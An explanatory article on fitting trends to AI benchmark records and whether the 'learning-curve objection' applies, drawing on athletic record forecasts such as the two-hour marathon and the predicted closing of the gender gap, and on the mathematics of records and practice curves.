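# Extrapolating AI benchmark records: trend fitting and the learning-curve objection

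## What a record trend is and why early records may mislead

Extrapolating AI benchmark records means fitting a curve to the best results AI systems have achieved on a test, then using it to estimate what systems will score later or would have scored earlier. Forecasters use the method to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. Statistics teachers use the same exercise with running records, mostly as a cautionary example. Part of their warning is the learning-curve objection that early results in a new event reflect people learning the event, so nobody should extend a trend fitted to them. How strongly this objection applies to AI depends on where the early gains on AI tests come from.

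### Benchmarks, records and typical performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A thousand exam questions, with the percentage of right answers as the score, would be a simple one. Because the tasks and the rule stay fixed, a score from 2024 can stand next to one from 2026. The comparison stops being useful at saturation, the state in which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models did the primary drafting of their report, for the research organisation RAND; the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

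A test that is soon saturated gives only a short trend, because scores on the harder test that replaces it do not continue the old line. Scores on one test also reveal little about scores on another. For example, the Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. Researchers have since built measures that span many tests, including the 50% time horizon, which rates a system by how long its tasks take people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

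Forecasters usually fit their curves to a record series, which lists the best result so far by date. Such a series can never get worse, and it tends to improve even when ability stays the same, because the best of twenty random draws is on average better than the best of ten. In *Evolution of Athletic Records*, Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007) calculated the size of this effect by treating each year's best result as a random draw from an unchanging distribution. They used results from the German championships of 1973–1984 to predict the best result of 1985–1996 in 22 men's disciplines, assuming that athletes would not improve. In 18 of the 22, the actual best fell within two standard deviations of the prediction. In the other four, the discus, the 110 m hurdles and two walking events, athletes beat the prediction by enough to indicate real progress. For world records, they found true improvement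 in only 20–50% of disciplines using the same analysis.

The number of competitors matters in the same way. Calling Bullshit's *World records as measures of senescence*, a case study from a university course on misleading data, simulates populations that differ only in size, with everyone's score drawn from the same distribution. The best of ten people scored less than a third as high as the best of a million.

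A record is set by an exceptional competitor on an exceptional day. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of the sprinter Usain Bolt, who would probably have run slower the day after setting a world record, because the record also depended on a good track, a loud crowd and the right mood. An AI record, the best score any team has got from any system, also depends partly on circumstances. These include the harness (the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts) and elicitation, the work of getting a given model to perform as well as it can. If fifty teams attempt a benchmark that only five attempted before, the record will probably rise somewhat even if none of them has a better model.

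### Three curves and three ways to extend them

Write y for the record and t for the date. The simplest curve is a straight line:

y = a + bt

In a linear trend, the record changes by the same amount, b, every year. The Physics Hypertextbook's *Linear Regression* fits the line y = 27.84 − 0.009052t to the men's 100 m world record, where y is the time in seconds and t is the calendar year. The record falls by about a hundredth of a second a year, and the line accounts for 90% of the variation in the data.

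An exponential curve changes by the same *factor* every year:

y = A·e^(kt)

When k is positive, the quantity has a doubling time of 0.69/k years. An exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on such a chart of AI progress may represent very fast growth.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling C:

y = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

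Here t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten, and the value there is half the ceiling. Athletic records sometimes have roughly this shape. According to Popular Science's *Will Athletes Ever Stop Breaking Records?*, the biostatistician Alan Nevill found that world records accumulate slowly at first, accelerate as new technologies spread and more people compete, then flatten.

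These curves are often indistinguishable in early data. Suppose the record on a benchmark with a ceiling of 100% follows a logistic curve with k = 1 per year. The record is 1.8% four years before the inflection point, 4.7% a year later, and 11.9% the year after that. An exponential curve through the first two values gives 12.5% for the third year, and any noise in the scores would make that indistinguishable from 11.9%. Two years later, the exponential curve gives 87% and the logistic curve gives 50%.

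Trend extrapolation extends a fitted curve beyond the period of the data, usually forward. Backward extrapolation extends the curve to dates before the first data point used in the fit. Both can give absurd results. The Physics Hypertextbook's line for the men's 100 m record reaches zero seconds around the year 3076. The same line gives a record of 27.84 seconds for the year zero, and the Hypertextbook objects that surely someone alive then could have beaten it. Calling Bullshit's case study *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times* extends a line fitted to modern Olympic winning times back to the first Games in 776 BC and gets almost exactly 40 seconds, the pace of a reasonably brisk walk.

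A trend line sometimes matches earlier records when extended backward, but this is weak evidence that it will predict future ones. In a 1992 letter to *Nature*, which Cherry reprints for statistics students in *Will women soon outrun men?*, the physiologists Brian Whipp and Susan Ward fitted straight lines to twentieth-century running records. They reported that the records available from the 1860s agreed with their lines. The lines also predicted that women would overtake men in the marathon in 1998, which did not happen.

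A hindcast is a different test, despite the similar name, in which the forecaster fits a method only to older data and scores it on later data that are already known. The German championship exercise was a hindcast. A hindcast needs a baseline for comparison, usually the forecast that nothing will change. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) beat that baseline on held-out records from speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible.

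### What "learning curve" means here

A learning curve plots performance against experience. Performance usually improves quickly at first, then more slowly. The term has at least three uses, which differ in who is learning.

In psychology, a learning curve describes one person's progress, such as a typist's speed plotted against hours of practice. In economics and engineering, it describes a whole industry or community. Under Wright's Law, the standard example, the cost of making a product falls at a predictable rate as production grows. The nth unit costs c₁·n^(−b), where c₁ is the cost of the first, so every doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by the same percentage (20% if b is about 0.32). The rate varies by product. Second Thoughts notes that wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than transistors or solar panels. Machine-learning researchers use the term for a plot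 of a model's performance against the amount of training data.

The learning-curve objection uses "learning" in the community sense, meaning what people have found out about the event. In sport, the community is the athletes, coaches and equipment makers, and in AI it is the developers and the people who run the tests. Models may keep improving with more training data, but that does not answer the objection, which is about what people learn rather than what models learn.

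A learning curve also has experience on its horizontal axis, while a record trend has dates. If newcomers fit ten years' worth of attempts into one year, the trend per year steepens even though people learn no more from each attempt than before. Gembris and colleagues describe the purely statistical version of this, in which adding participants has the same effect on records as compressing the time axis.

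### The objection, step by step

Writers on sport usually make the argument in a sentence. Prospect's *Numbers game*, for instance, calls extrapolation particularly uncertain for women's distance running because women began serious training in those events only towards the end of the twentieth century. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A new event has few competitors, and their methods are untried.
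2. The early gains come mostly from fixing that: more people enter, and they find better techniques, training and equipment.
3. A curve fitted to the early years therefore measures how fast people were fixing it.
4. The fixing had not begun before the event existed, and it slows once the event has matured.
5. So the slope of the early years holds neither before them nor after them.

The women's marathon fits the pattern well. According to *Researcher bias and the enduring gap* (Rohrer, 2024), the record improved rapidly in the 1970s and early 1980s, while women were gaining opportunities to compete and earn money from running, and then progress slowed abruptly.

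Premise 2 combines two separate mechanisms. Extra entrants raise the record because the best result in a larger group is likely to be higher by chance alone, as in the simulation with ten people and a million. Better methods raise the record by improving what each competitor can do. Both produce a steep early slope, but only better methods would also raise typical performance.

Premise 4 is the shakiest, at least in the forward direction, because progress in a mature event can speed up again. Popular Science points out that some sports have had several periods of acceleration, as when carbon fibre in cycling and low-drag fabrics in swimming each set off a run of new records long after people had learned the basics. An early slope that is wrong for the next decade can therefore be roughly right for a later one. The backward direction is safer, because skills and equipment could hardly have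 improved an event's results before people developed them.

### Two objections that often travel with it

Critics of record forecasts tend to raise several complaints at once. One is that the data cover too short a period relative to the length of the forecast. Calling Bullshit faults the Olympic sprint forecast for using 104 years of results to predict several hundred years ahead. This complaint would apply even to a mature event, and a forecaster can meet it by collecting a longer series or forecasting less far ahead. Neither step necessarily answers the learning-curve objection, because even a five-year forecast can fail if the learning ends in the second year.

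The other complaint is that performance has a limit. Running times cannot fall below zero, and human physiology presumably keeps them well above it. *The Citius End* (Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues, 2008) analysed 3,263 world records and estimated that they stood at 75% of their eventual limits in 1896 and had reached 99% by the time of the study. A forecaster can allow for a limit by fitting a curve that levels off, such as the logistic. But the limit matters mainly for forward extrapolation, while the learning-curve objection applies to extrapolation in either direction.

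A flattening record series does not by itself show whether methods have stopped improving or performance is nearing a limit. The magazine Outside observes that in mature sports such as track and field "the low-hanging fruit is gone", which could mean either that methods are exhausted or that athletes are close to their physical limits. If a new technique makes records fall quickly again, the limit was further off than it looked. AI benchmarks add a complication because scores cannot exceed 100%. The curve has to flatten near that ceiling even if the systems keep improving, so flattening there is no evidence that early learning has run out.

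### What would count for or against it in AI

The most direct way to test the objection on a single benchmark is to hold the model fixed. If teams raise the record a long way using a model that was already available when the benchmark came out, the gains come from better harnesses and elicitation, and premise 2 is true of that benchmark. If the record hardly moves until a new model arrives, and then jumps with the same harness, premise 2 looks false.

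Researchers can test the curve's backward extrapolation by running a model from before the benchmark existed, with the best current harness, and comparing its score with the fitted curve's value for its release date. A much higher score would mean that the curve understated what earlier systems could do, just as lines fitted to sprint records understate how fast the ancient Greeks ran. A score close to the curve would count against the learning-curve objection.

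The forward half can be tested with a hindcast, which fits a trend to the first part of a record series, predicts the rest, and checks whether the early slope holds while scores are still well below the ceiling. One success would be weak evidence against premise 4, but regular success across many benchmarks would be hard to reconcile with it. The objection would also be weaker if a given set of models showed the same rate of progress on a new test that nobody had prepared for as on one that developers had worked on for years.

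Without results of this kind, applying the objection to AI is an argument by analogy. Premise 1 carries over almost literally, since a benchmark has few entrants and no settled harness on the day of its release, but Premise 2 does not. Human bodies change little over a few decades, so a rapid fall in a running record must come largely from changes in participation, training and equipment. The AI systems competing in 2026 are different from those of 2023, so a steep slope may simply mean that developers have built better ones. Athletic history therefore cannot show how much of an AI trend comes from learning the test and how much from better systems.

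The analogy can be extended by treating AI development as a whole as "the event". In this version, the untried methods are those of building large models, and the new entrants are laboratories and investors. The early gains are real gains in ability, but their pace reflects a build-up of money and people that cannot continue at the same rate forever. Nobody can test this by swapping harnesses, and there is only one such history, so the evidence has to come from other fields that went through a comparable build-up. Athletics has some of the longest records.

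## Athletic records and the forecasts made from them

Running records go back more than a century, and the target dates of several published forecasts based on them have now passed. The two best known predicted that women would overtake men, and statistics teachers still use them as cautionary examples. The learning-curve objection was only one of several that critics raised. A later straight-line forecast for the men's marathon predicted less improvement than actually occurred.

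### Two forecasts that women would overtake men

In a 1992 letter to *Nature*, Whipp and Ward converted world records into average running speeds, decade by decade, and fitted a straight line to each event. According to the letter, which Cherry reprints, men's speeds had risen by 5.69 to 7.57 metres per minute each decade at most distances, and by 9.18 in the marathon. Women's speeds had risen about twice as fast as men's from 200 m to 1,500 m, and four times as fast in the marathon, at 37.75 metres per minute each decade. Extended forward, the men's and women's lines crossed in the first half of the twenty-first century for the shorter races, and in 1998 for the marathon, at a time of 2:01:59.

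Whipp and Ward knew this looked improbable. They pointed out that none of the women holding these records could have met the men's qualifying standard for the 1992 Olympics. But the difference in the rates of improvement impressed them, and they left open whether those rates would slow.

The rates did slow. Men first ran faster than 2:01:59 in 2018, twenty years later than forecast, and women still have not. The women's record is 2:09:56, which Ruth Chepngetich ran in 2024. It stands despite her 2025 doping ban because she ran it before her positive test, according to Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026). In December 2020, Cherry found that women's records in the shorter events were still more than 10% slower than men's, and that the women's 200 m and 800 m records dated from the 1980s.

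The marathon lines were already wrong when the letter appeared. Projected back from the 1998 crossing at the published slope, the women's line gives a record of roughly 2:10:30 for January 1992, which is faster than the actual record still was at the end of 2020 (2:14:04). The men's line gives about 2:04 for January 1992, when the actual record was 2:06:50. Comparing the lines with the records of the day would have shown the error. Extended further back, the women's line gives walking pace around 1930 and a speed of zero in about 1906.

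Twelve years later, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004), in *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, fitted straight lines to a century of winning times in the Olympic 100 m. The women's times began in 1928, when women first ran the event. The lines accounted for 88% of the variation in the men's times and 79% in the women's. With T in seconds and t the calendar year, the published forecasts imply roughly these equations:

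Women: T = 10.57 − 0.0168(t − 2008)

Men: T = 9.73 − 0.0110(t − 2008)

The women's line starts higher and falls faster. The two lines cross just before the 2156 Games, for which the forecast winning times are 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95% interval for the first Games at which the women's champion is faster runs from 2064 to 2788. This interval covers only uncertainty about where two straight lines cross and does not allow for the real trends bending.

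Tatem and colleagues tried more complicated curves, but none fitted significantly better than a straight line. This is weak evidence for a linear trend, because one race every four years gives too few points to reveal a gentle bend. They may not have meant the forecast very seriously. Tatem called it a purely academic exercise, according to Scientific American's *Data Trends Suggest Women Will Outrun Men in 2156*, and *Calling Bullshit* suggests that the paper may have been a joke about extrapolation.

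The lines predicted results reasonably well over a short period. Calling Bullshit added the results of the next three Games, and all of them fell inside the original intervals. The men's line hardly changed when refitted, but three of the new women's times were well above the old line, so the women's line flattened and the two lines now crossed more than eighty years later.

### Objections to the line and to the data

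The best-known reply to the 2156 forecast came from Kenneth Rice, who extended the lines further. He wrote that a more interesting race should take place in about 2636, with times of less than zero seconds. The women's line reaches zero then, and the men's in about 2890. The upper end of the forecast interval, 2788, is therefore about 150 years after the central estimate for women reaches zero.

Rice's objection concerns limits rather than learning, and a forecaster can answer it with a curve that levels off. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* (2012) fits such a curve to the Olympic 100 m. The model gives each sex a limiting time and predicts that women will always be slower than men, by a margin that settles at about 14%. The women's limit is less certain because women had run the event at only 19 Games, compared with 26 for men.

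A high-school biology class in Texas complained that the data cover too short a period for such a long forecast, and Calling Bullshit repeats the complaint.

Another reader, Reinboud, criticized the use of only Olympic winners. Her letter, which Rohrer cites against the assumption of endless steady improvement, used the ten best performances of each year instead. This gave forty times as much data with much less scatter, and the trend visibly curved. She explained that an athlete who goes from two training sessions a week to three improves a lot but gains less from each further session, and she expected a whole sport to follow the same pattern. A trend that looks straight might therefore consist of several curves, one for each change in training or drug control.

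This reasoning resembles the learning-curve objection, since both involve gains that shrink with experience. But a bend alone is not enough to identify the cause, which could also be a physical limit, fewer people taking up the sport or stricter drug tests.

### Women's access to the sport

The learning-curve objection is that the steep slope Whipp and Ward extended to 1998 covers years in which women were still gaining entry to the marathon. In 1967 Kathrine Switzer pretended to be a man to enter the Boston Marathon, and the organiser tried to remove her from the race. *Do women reduce the gap to men in ultra-marathon running?* recounts that Boston officially accepted women only in 1972. The Olympics had no women's marathon until 1984.

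The size and timing of the gains fit this account. According to the 2026 review *Physiological Basis of Sex Differences in Human Performance and Exercise-Associated Pathology*, the women's marathon record improved by 25% in the 55 years after organisers first let women race the distance, while the men's improved by less than 5%. Most of the women's improvement came in the early decades. *The gender difference in distance running performance has plateaued* (1998) examined world rankings from 1980 to 1996 and found that the gap had stopped closing as women's opportunities to train and compete approached those of men.

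Rohrer measures the plateau by averaging the gap between men's and women's records over the Olympic running events. The gap was 10.2% in January 1990 and 11.2% in January 2024, or 10.7% if the later figure includes women's marathon records set with male pacemakers. He cites a 2023 consensus statement by Hunter and colleagues, who attribute men's advantage to differences in sex chromosomes and in hormones from puberty, particularly testosterone. If they are right, better access could close only part of the original gap, and women had closed most of that part by the late 1980s.

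Drug use is a rival explanation, at least in the sprints. Sportscience News' *The Gender Gap* (1997) analysed forty years of top performances and found that the fastest women had begun to slow down while the men kept improving, and suggested that reduced use of anabolic steroids was the cause. In *Expanding the Gap*, Hallam and Amorim (2022) suggest that steroids may have narrowed the sprint gap in the 1980s, before random drug testing began in 1989, by helping women more than men, who already have high testosterone. Tatem and colleagues saw no sign of a drug effect in the Olympic 100 m, though a series with one race every four years could easily miss it.

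Better access explains why improvement slowed, but it can hardly explain why the best women got slower, since athletes do not usually lose their knowledge of training. The drug explanation accounts better for that decline. Access probably matters more in the marathon, where organisers barred women until about 1970. The two causes also overlap in time, so nobody can separate their effects using the record series alone.

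Access can even support the opposite forecast. Tatem and colleagues noted that, according to some, the gap could keep closing because only a minority of the world's women had had the chance to compete. On that view, the learning phase was far from over in 2004. A forecaster can know that early gains came from new opportunities without knowing when those opportunities will run out. Whipp and Ward needed some other sign that they were running out, and they had one in the flattening records of the 1980s.

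### The mile record in seconds and in speed

Gelman and Nolan, in *Teaching Statistics*, use the record for the mile as an example of a time series. Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, in *Regression and Other Stories*, fit a line to it, with y the record in seconds and x the calendar year:

y = 1007 − 0.393x

The line gives 1,007 seconds (16:47) for the year 0, which is a brisk walking pace. It gives 260 seconds (4:20) for 1900 and 221 seconds (3:41) for 2000, and reaches zero at x = 1007/0.393, or about 2562.

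These results depend on whether the line is fitted to times or to speeds. Rohrer points out that Whipp and Ward assumed a steady rise in speed, while Tatem and colleagues assumed a steady fall in time. These assumptions contradict each other because time is distance divided by speed. A steady fall in time requires speed to rise by more each year, whereas a steady rise in speed takes less off the time each year.

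A second line for the mile shows how much this matters. It matches the first in 1900 and 2000 but rises steadily in speed:

| Year | Steady change in time | Steady change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1338 | 8:01 | runner at a standstill |
| 1950 | 4:00.7 | 3:59.0 |
| 2100 | 3:01.7 | 3:12.0 |
| 2562 | zero seconds | about 2:00 |

Within the twentieth century, the line fitted to times and the line fitted to speeds never differ by much more than a second and a half, so a forecaster could not choose between them by looking at the fit. A century later they differ by ten seconds. The time line eventually gives impossible results in the distant future, while the speed line gives them in the past. Rice's argument about negative times therefore does not apply to Whipp and Ward, whose speed lines never predict a negative time when extended forward.

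A line that avoids an impossible date can still be inaccurate. In both versions, the mile record falls by several seconds in the early twenty-first century, and the line fitted to times drops 4.7 seconds every twelve years. But according to the website sheets.works, the mile record did not change between 2014 and 2026. The marathon record fell by 3 minutes 27 seconds in the same period.

### The two-hour marathon

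The men's marathon is the best case for fitting a straight line to athletic records. In *Two hour marathon in 2041*, Downey (2014) fitted a line to the speed of each world record since 1970 and extended it to 13.1 miles per hour, the pace of a two-hour race. Unlike the earlier forecasters, he also explained why the trend should be straight.

Downey's explanation starts from how rare great runners are. A runner needs aerobic capacity, springy tendons, the right build, tolerance of pain and several other qualities, which are largely unrelated to one another. Downey assumed that the weakest of them limits a person's potential. In a simulation with ten such factors, the fastest of 100,000 people reached only about 65% of the theoretical maximum. With a single factor, the fastest would have come close to 98%. So even a population of seven billion might not have produced a runner near the limit.

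He then considered how often records would fall as more people tried. If the current record holder was the best of 100 people, it takes about another 100 to find someone better. The next record takes about 200 more, and the one after that 400. If the same number of people tried each year, records would fall less and less often. But if the number trying grows exponentially, the growth cancels the slowdown and the record improves by about the same amount each year. In this model, records keep improving even though no generation is more able than the last.

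Downey therefore expected the line to continue for as long as the pool of potential runners grows exponentially. He added that the slope could steepen if economic development gave more people the chance to become professionals. Growth in the pool may also explain why women's early records improved so fast. When women gained access to the marathon, the pool of candidates grew much faster than any population does, and it could not keep growing at that rate.

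Downey also checked that the pace was plausible. The half-marathon record was already faster than two-hour marathon pace, so the speed he predicted had already been sustained over a long distance. Whipp and Ward had made an equivalent check against the men's Olympic qualifying standard, and the result counted against their forecast.

Downey's choice of starting date mattered a great deal, because he left out the years before 1970, when, as he acknowledged, marathon times had improved quickly. *Sabastian Sawe ran the first sub-2-hour marathon* (Olson, 2026) charts the full series from 1908, when the record was 2:55:18. By 1967 it had fallen to 2:09:36, a gain of almost 46 minutes in 59 years. Over the next 59 years it fell by only another 10 minutes. A straight line in speed through the 1908 and 1967 records would have reached a two-hour marathon around 1985.

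Downey still had to revise his forecast as new records arrived. In 2014 he predicted a two-hour marathon in 2041. His September 2018 update was titled "two hour marathon in 2031, maybe", although his later posts give his earlier prediction as 2036, plus or minus five years. After Eliud Kipchoge's record of September 2022, Downey moved the date a year earlier in *On pace for 2-hour marathon in 2035*. A year later, in *Another step toward a two-hour marathon*, Downey (2023) predicted 2033, plus or minus six years. Using only records since 1998, when the slope seemed to have changed, he got 2032, plus or minus five. The latest records were above the long-term trend, and he said he would bet on the early end of the range.

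Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026. World Athletics' July 2026 press release, *Ratified*, confirms it as the first marathon under two hours in a race eligible for records, and the record still stood in late November. Downey's 2014 forecast put the first marathon under two hours fifteen years too late. Both of the ranges he forecast in 2023 began in 2027, so they narrowly missed as well.

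The economist Simon Angus came closer. In 2019 he published a date of May 2032 for a sub-two-hour marathon, and in 2023 he moved it to March 2027, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lowering the marathon mark*. 220 Triathlon's *How likely was Sabastian Sawe's world record at the London Marathon* explains that the 2032 date was when he put the odds at 1 in 10, and that he had given 2024 a 5% chance. Neither published date was one by which he thought the feat more likely than not. Under his 2019 model, a sub-two-hour run in 2026 was possible but unlikely.

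Sceptics did no better. In 2013, after the record improved by 15 seconds to 2:03:23, the sports physiologist Ross Tucker wrote that talk of two hours on that basis was "just not feasible", as quoted in Rethinking Athletics' *Sub-2 marathon* (2026). Tucker set no date, and he was right that a single 15-second improvement is weak evidence for a two-hour marathon. But the remaining gap closed within thirteen years. Even Sawe said in November 2026 that he had expected it to take longer, according to Flashscore's *Kenya's Sabastian Sawe wins inaugural World Athletics Moment of the Year Award* (2026).

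The men's marathon record speed rose by about 3.7 metres per minute per decade from 1967 to 2014, and by about 8.5 from 2014 to 2026. NBC Sports credits shoe technology with helping to bring the record towards two hours from 2018 onwards. Three men beat the old record in Sawe's race, which suggests that the faster improvement was not due only to one exceptional runner.

A 2019 run outside the record series was also a clear warning, because it showed that a runner could already finish inside two hours with enough help. Kipchoge covered the marathon distance in 1:59:40 in Vienna, with 41 pacemakers taking turns and a car projecting the pace onto the road. World Athletics never counted the run as a record, so Downey's fit did not include it.

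### Why some lines lasted longer than others

The length of a forecast does not explain whether it failed. Whipp and Ward's marathon forecast covered only six years and was badly wrong. Olympic 100 m results stayed within the fitted lines' intervals for twelve years, and the lines became absurd only when extended for centuries. Downey's 27-year forecast failed after twelve years.

The age of the event when the data were collected explains more. In three cases, the same method worked better for men, who had been competing longer, than for women. Whipp and Ward's marathon line was further off for women than for men. The men's line for the Olympic 100 m barely changed over three more Games, while the women's flattened. Downey told readers that his marathon analysis did not work for women, because the women's record had gone unbroken for two long stretches. However, all three comparisons are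 between male and female runners, so drug use and the shift to male pacemakers may account for some of the difference.

Downey also treated his line as provisional. He said what had to remain true for it to continue, looked for a change in slope, and refitted it when new records came in. Whipp and Ward, by contrast, fitted a single line to data that already showed a change in slope.

Downey was still too cautious, and his explanation for the straight line may not apply to the final years. If a growing pool of runners had driven the marathon record down after 2014, the mile record should probably have fallen too, unless the best runners were moving to the marathon. Better road-racing shoes more easily explain why the marathon record fell and the mile record didn't, and those shoes arrived when the men's marathon was more than a century old.

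## What the mathematics of records and growth curves allows

Luck, growing participation, better methods and physical limits all affect athletic records, and the records alone rarely show how much each contributed. Mathematical models can treat these factors separately. Practice curves directly support the learning-curve objection, because gains from practice shrink. But according to the theory of records, luck alone can also produce fast early gains, and later flattening may come from a test's maximum score rather than from learning. Early data cannot show where a logistic curve will level off, so the curve supports neither trend extrapolation nor the objection to it.

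### Records without improvement

Suppose ability never changes, so that every attempt is a random draw from the same distribution. After n attempts, each is equally likely to be the best so far. The chance that the nth attempt sets a record is therefore 1/n, or 50% for the second attempt, 10% for the tenth and 1% for the hundredth. Krug points out in *Records in a changing world* that this holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

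Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, counting the first attempt as one:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

The expected best result rises too. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), the table gives it in standard deviations above the average attempt.

| Attempts | Expected records | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.51 |
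| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.24 |

The first ten attempts raise the expected best by 1.54 standard deviations, the next ninety by 0.97, and the next nine hundred by 0.73. If attempts arrive at a steady rate, the record series looks like a learning curve even though nobody has learned anything. A steep start therefore does not show that people were learning the event. Extending the early slope would still be a mistake, so the critic's advice against it would hold even where learning did not cause the steep start.

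The best result rises with the number of attempts at a rate that depends on the distribution of results. Calling Bullshit simulated populations of different sizes using three distributions. Population size mattered least with the normal distribution and most with the log-normal, in which extreme results are more common. Gembris and colleagues, who assumed a normal distribution, expected German reunification to have little effect on the country's records, though it raised the population from about 60 to 80 million.

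Long gaps between records are also normal when ability is constant. The chance that no record falls between attempt m and attempt n is m/n, because the best of all n attempts must then be among the first m. After 100 attempts, there is a 50% chance that the next 100 bring no record and a 10% chance that the next 900 bring none. Downey's doubling waits for marathon records follow the same pattern. Krug shows that the average wait is infinite, because very long waits are common enough to dominate the average. So a long-standing record is weak evidence that performance has reached a limit.

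### More attempts or better attempts

The 1/n rule needs adjusting when the number of attempts grows. If people make N₁ attempts in the first year, N₂ in the second and so on, the chance that year n brings a new record is that year's share of all attempts so far:

Pₙ = Nₙ / (N₁ + N₂ + ... + Nₙ)

If attempts double every year, each year contains just over half of all the attempts made so far. The chance of a new record that year therefore never falls below 50%, even if ability stays constant. More generally, if attempts grow by a factor of a each year, the chance approaches 1 − 1/a.

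Krug describes how the statistician Yang applied this to the Olympics. Yang estimated that the population grew by about 8% between one Games and the next. At that rate, the chance of a record in a given event settles at about 7%, or one record every 13 or 14 Games. Athletes broke Olympic records much more often than that, so Yang concluded that population growth could not explain them.

Ballerini and Resnick then tried a model in which performance itself improves by a fixed amount, c, from one Games to the next, plus random variation. The chance of a record again settles at a constant value. If the random variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for yearly best results, that value is 1 − e^(−c/b), where b measures the spread of the variation.

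These two formulas give the same answer when c = b × ln a. Doubling the number of attempts every year therefore produces records as often as improving every attempt by 0.69b a year. With this distribution, the best of N attempts is distributed exactly like a single attempt with b × ln N added. Even with a complete list of yearly bests, a forecaster therefore could not tell whether participation or performance had grown without knowing how many people tried or how well they typically did. The same would be true of record scores on an AI benchmark.

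More varied results are another possible cause. Krug shows that if the spread of a normal distribution keeps widening, the expected number of records eventually grows with (ln n)² rather than ln n, even if the average attempt gets no better. On a benchmark, this could happen if teams started trying more unusual harnesses, most of which lowered the score.

### Forecasts that treated progress as luck

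In 1985, Tryfos and Blackmore forecast records in six running events, from 1,000 m to the marathon. They assumed that ability was constant, an assumption Smith (1988) criticized as very restrictive. According to Gembris and colleagues, the forecasts significantly underestimated how far the records would fall, because performances in these events were improving.

Gembris and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used the yearly bests of 1980–1989 to estimate the best results of the 1990s. They gave their results as speeds, which correspond to these times:

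| Event | Estimate with constant ability | Actual best, 1990–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m hurdles | 12.92 s | 12.91 s |
| 5,000 m | 12:57 | 12:39 |
| 10,000 m | 27:11 | 26:23 |
| Marathon | 2:06:59 | 2:05:42 |

Luck can account for the hurdles, but not for the three long-distance races, all of which Tryfos and Blackmore had also tried to forecast.

The number of records in the mile also rules out constant ability among runners. Toxvaerd (2005), in *Record Breaking and Temporal Clustering*, counts 48 times between 1852 and 2005 that a runner equalled or beat the record. With constant ability, the expected number of records would reach 48 only after more than 10²⁰ attempts.

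Toxvaerd is mainly interested in how records bunch together. The marathon record fell nine times in 1909 and then not once between 1913 and 1920. He suggests that athletes mistake the current record for the limit of what is possible, and try harder once someone breaks it. John Landy, for example, beat Roger Bannister's time for the mile seven weeks after Bannister became the first to run it in under four minutes.

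Toxvaerd's statistical test compares the dates of records with dates scattered evenly over time. That is a poor comparison for a new event, because records crowd into the early years even when nobody changes their beliefs. The marathon series began in 1908, so luck could explain part of the 1909 cluster. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the mile, where runners broke the record three times in 1942, ninety years into the series. If Toxvaerd is right about later clusters like this one, people can learn something important about an event long after its early years.

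Counting records can also hide real progress. *Some Statistical Analyses of Track and Field Events* (Zimmerman, 2023) lists the best long jump for 36 of the years from 1962 to 1999. Five of these jumps, counting the first, were records within the list, close to the 4.2 expected if ability had stayed constant. But the average yearly best was about 30 cm longer in the last twelve of those years than in the first twelve. Bob Beamon's 8.90 m jump in 1968 was so long that this improvement produced no new record until 1991.

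A forecaster can allow for progress by adding a trend to the model. Smith did this, and Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record of less than two hours* applies his approach to the men's marathon, with a straight-line trend and a Gumbel distribution. It forecast that the year's best time would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and suggested the world record might do so a few years earlier. Sawe broke two hours in 2026, four years before the start of that range.

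Even a model that handles luck properly depends on the trend staying the same. *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?* (Mabe and Smith, 2026) uses the twenty best women's times at each Chicago Marathon from 1998 to 2024. The times clearly improved, but Mabe and Smith strongly suspect that the trend changed in the mid-2010s, and they focus particularly on 2016 because of Nike's Vaporfly shoes.

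### Practice curves

Psychologists have long described improvement with practice by a power law. If T is the time someone needs for a task after n practice sessions, then

T = A·n^(−b)

As with Wright's Law, each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same percentage. The main alternative is an exponential curve:

T = A·e^(−cn)

With an exponential curve, each *session* cuts the time by the same percentage. Under both curves, each session saves fewer seconds than the last. But the power law leaves much more improvement for later, so the choice of curve affects how soon a forecaster should expect progress to become negligible.

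Averaging can make exponential learners look as if they follow a power law. Suppose one student eliminates half of her remaining errors in every session and another eliminates a tenth. Both start with 100 errors. Their average falls to 70 after one session, a drop of 30%, and then to 53, a drop of 24%. By the eleventh session, the average is falling by only about 10% a session. Each student is still eliminating the same percentage of remaining errors, but the fast learner has almost none left, so the average now depends almost entirely on the slow learner.

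*Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves that with many learners the result can be an exact power law. Each learner's probability of error after t units of study is e^(−μt), where μ is that learner's speed. If speeds vary across learners according to a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b, the average probability of error is

(1 + bt)^(−a)

When a and b are both 1, the average error is 50% after one unit of study, 25% after three and 10% after nine. A single learner with the average speed would have an error rate of 37% after one unit, 5% after three and about 0.01% after nine. In simulations with these values, a power law fitted the average better than an exponential curve once there were more than a few learners.

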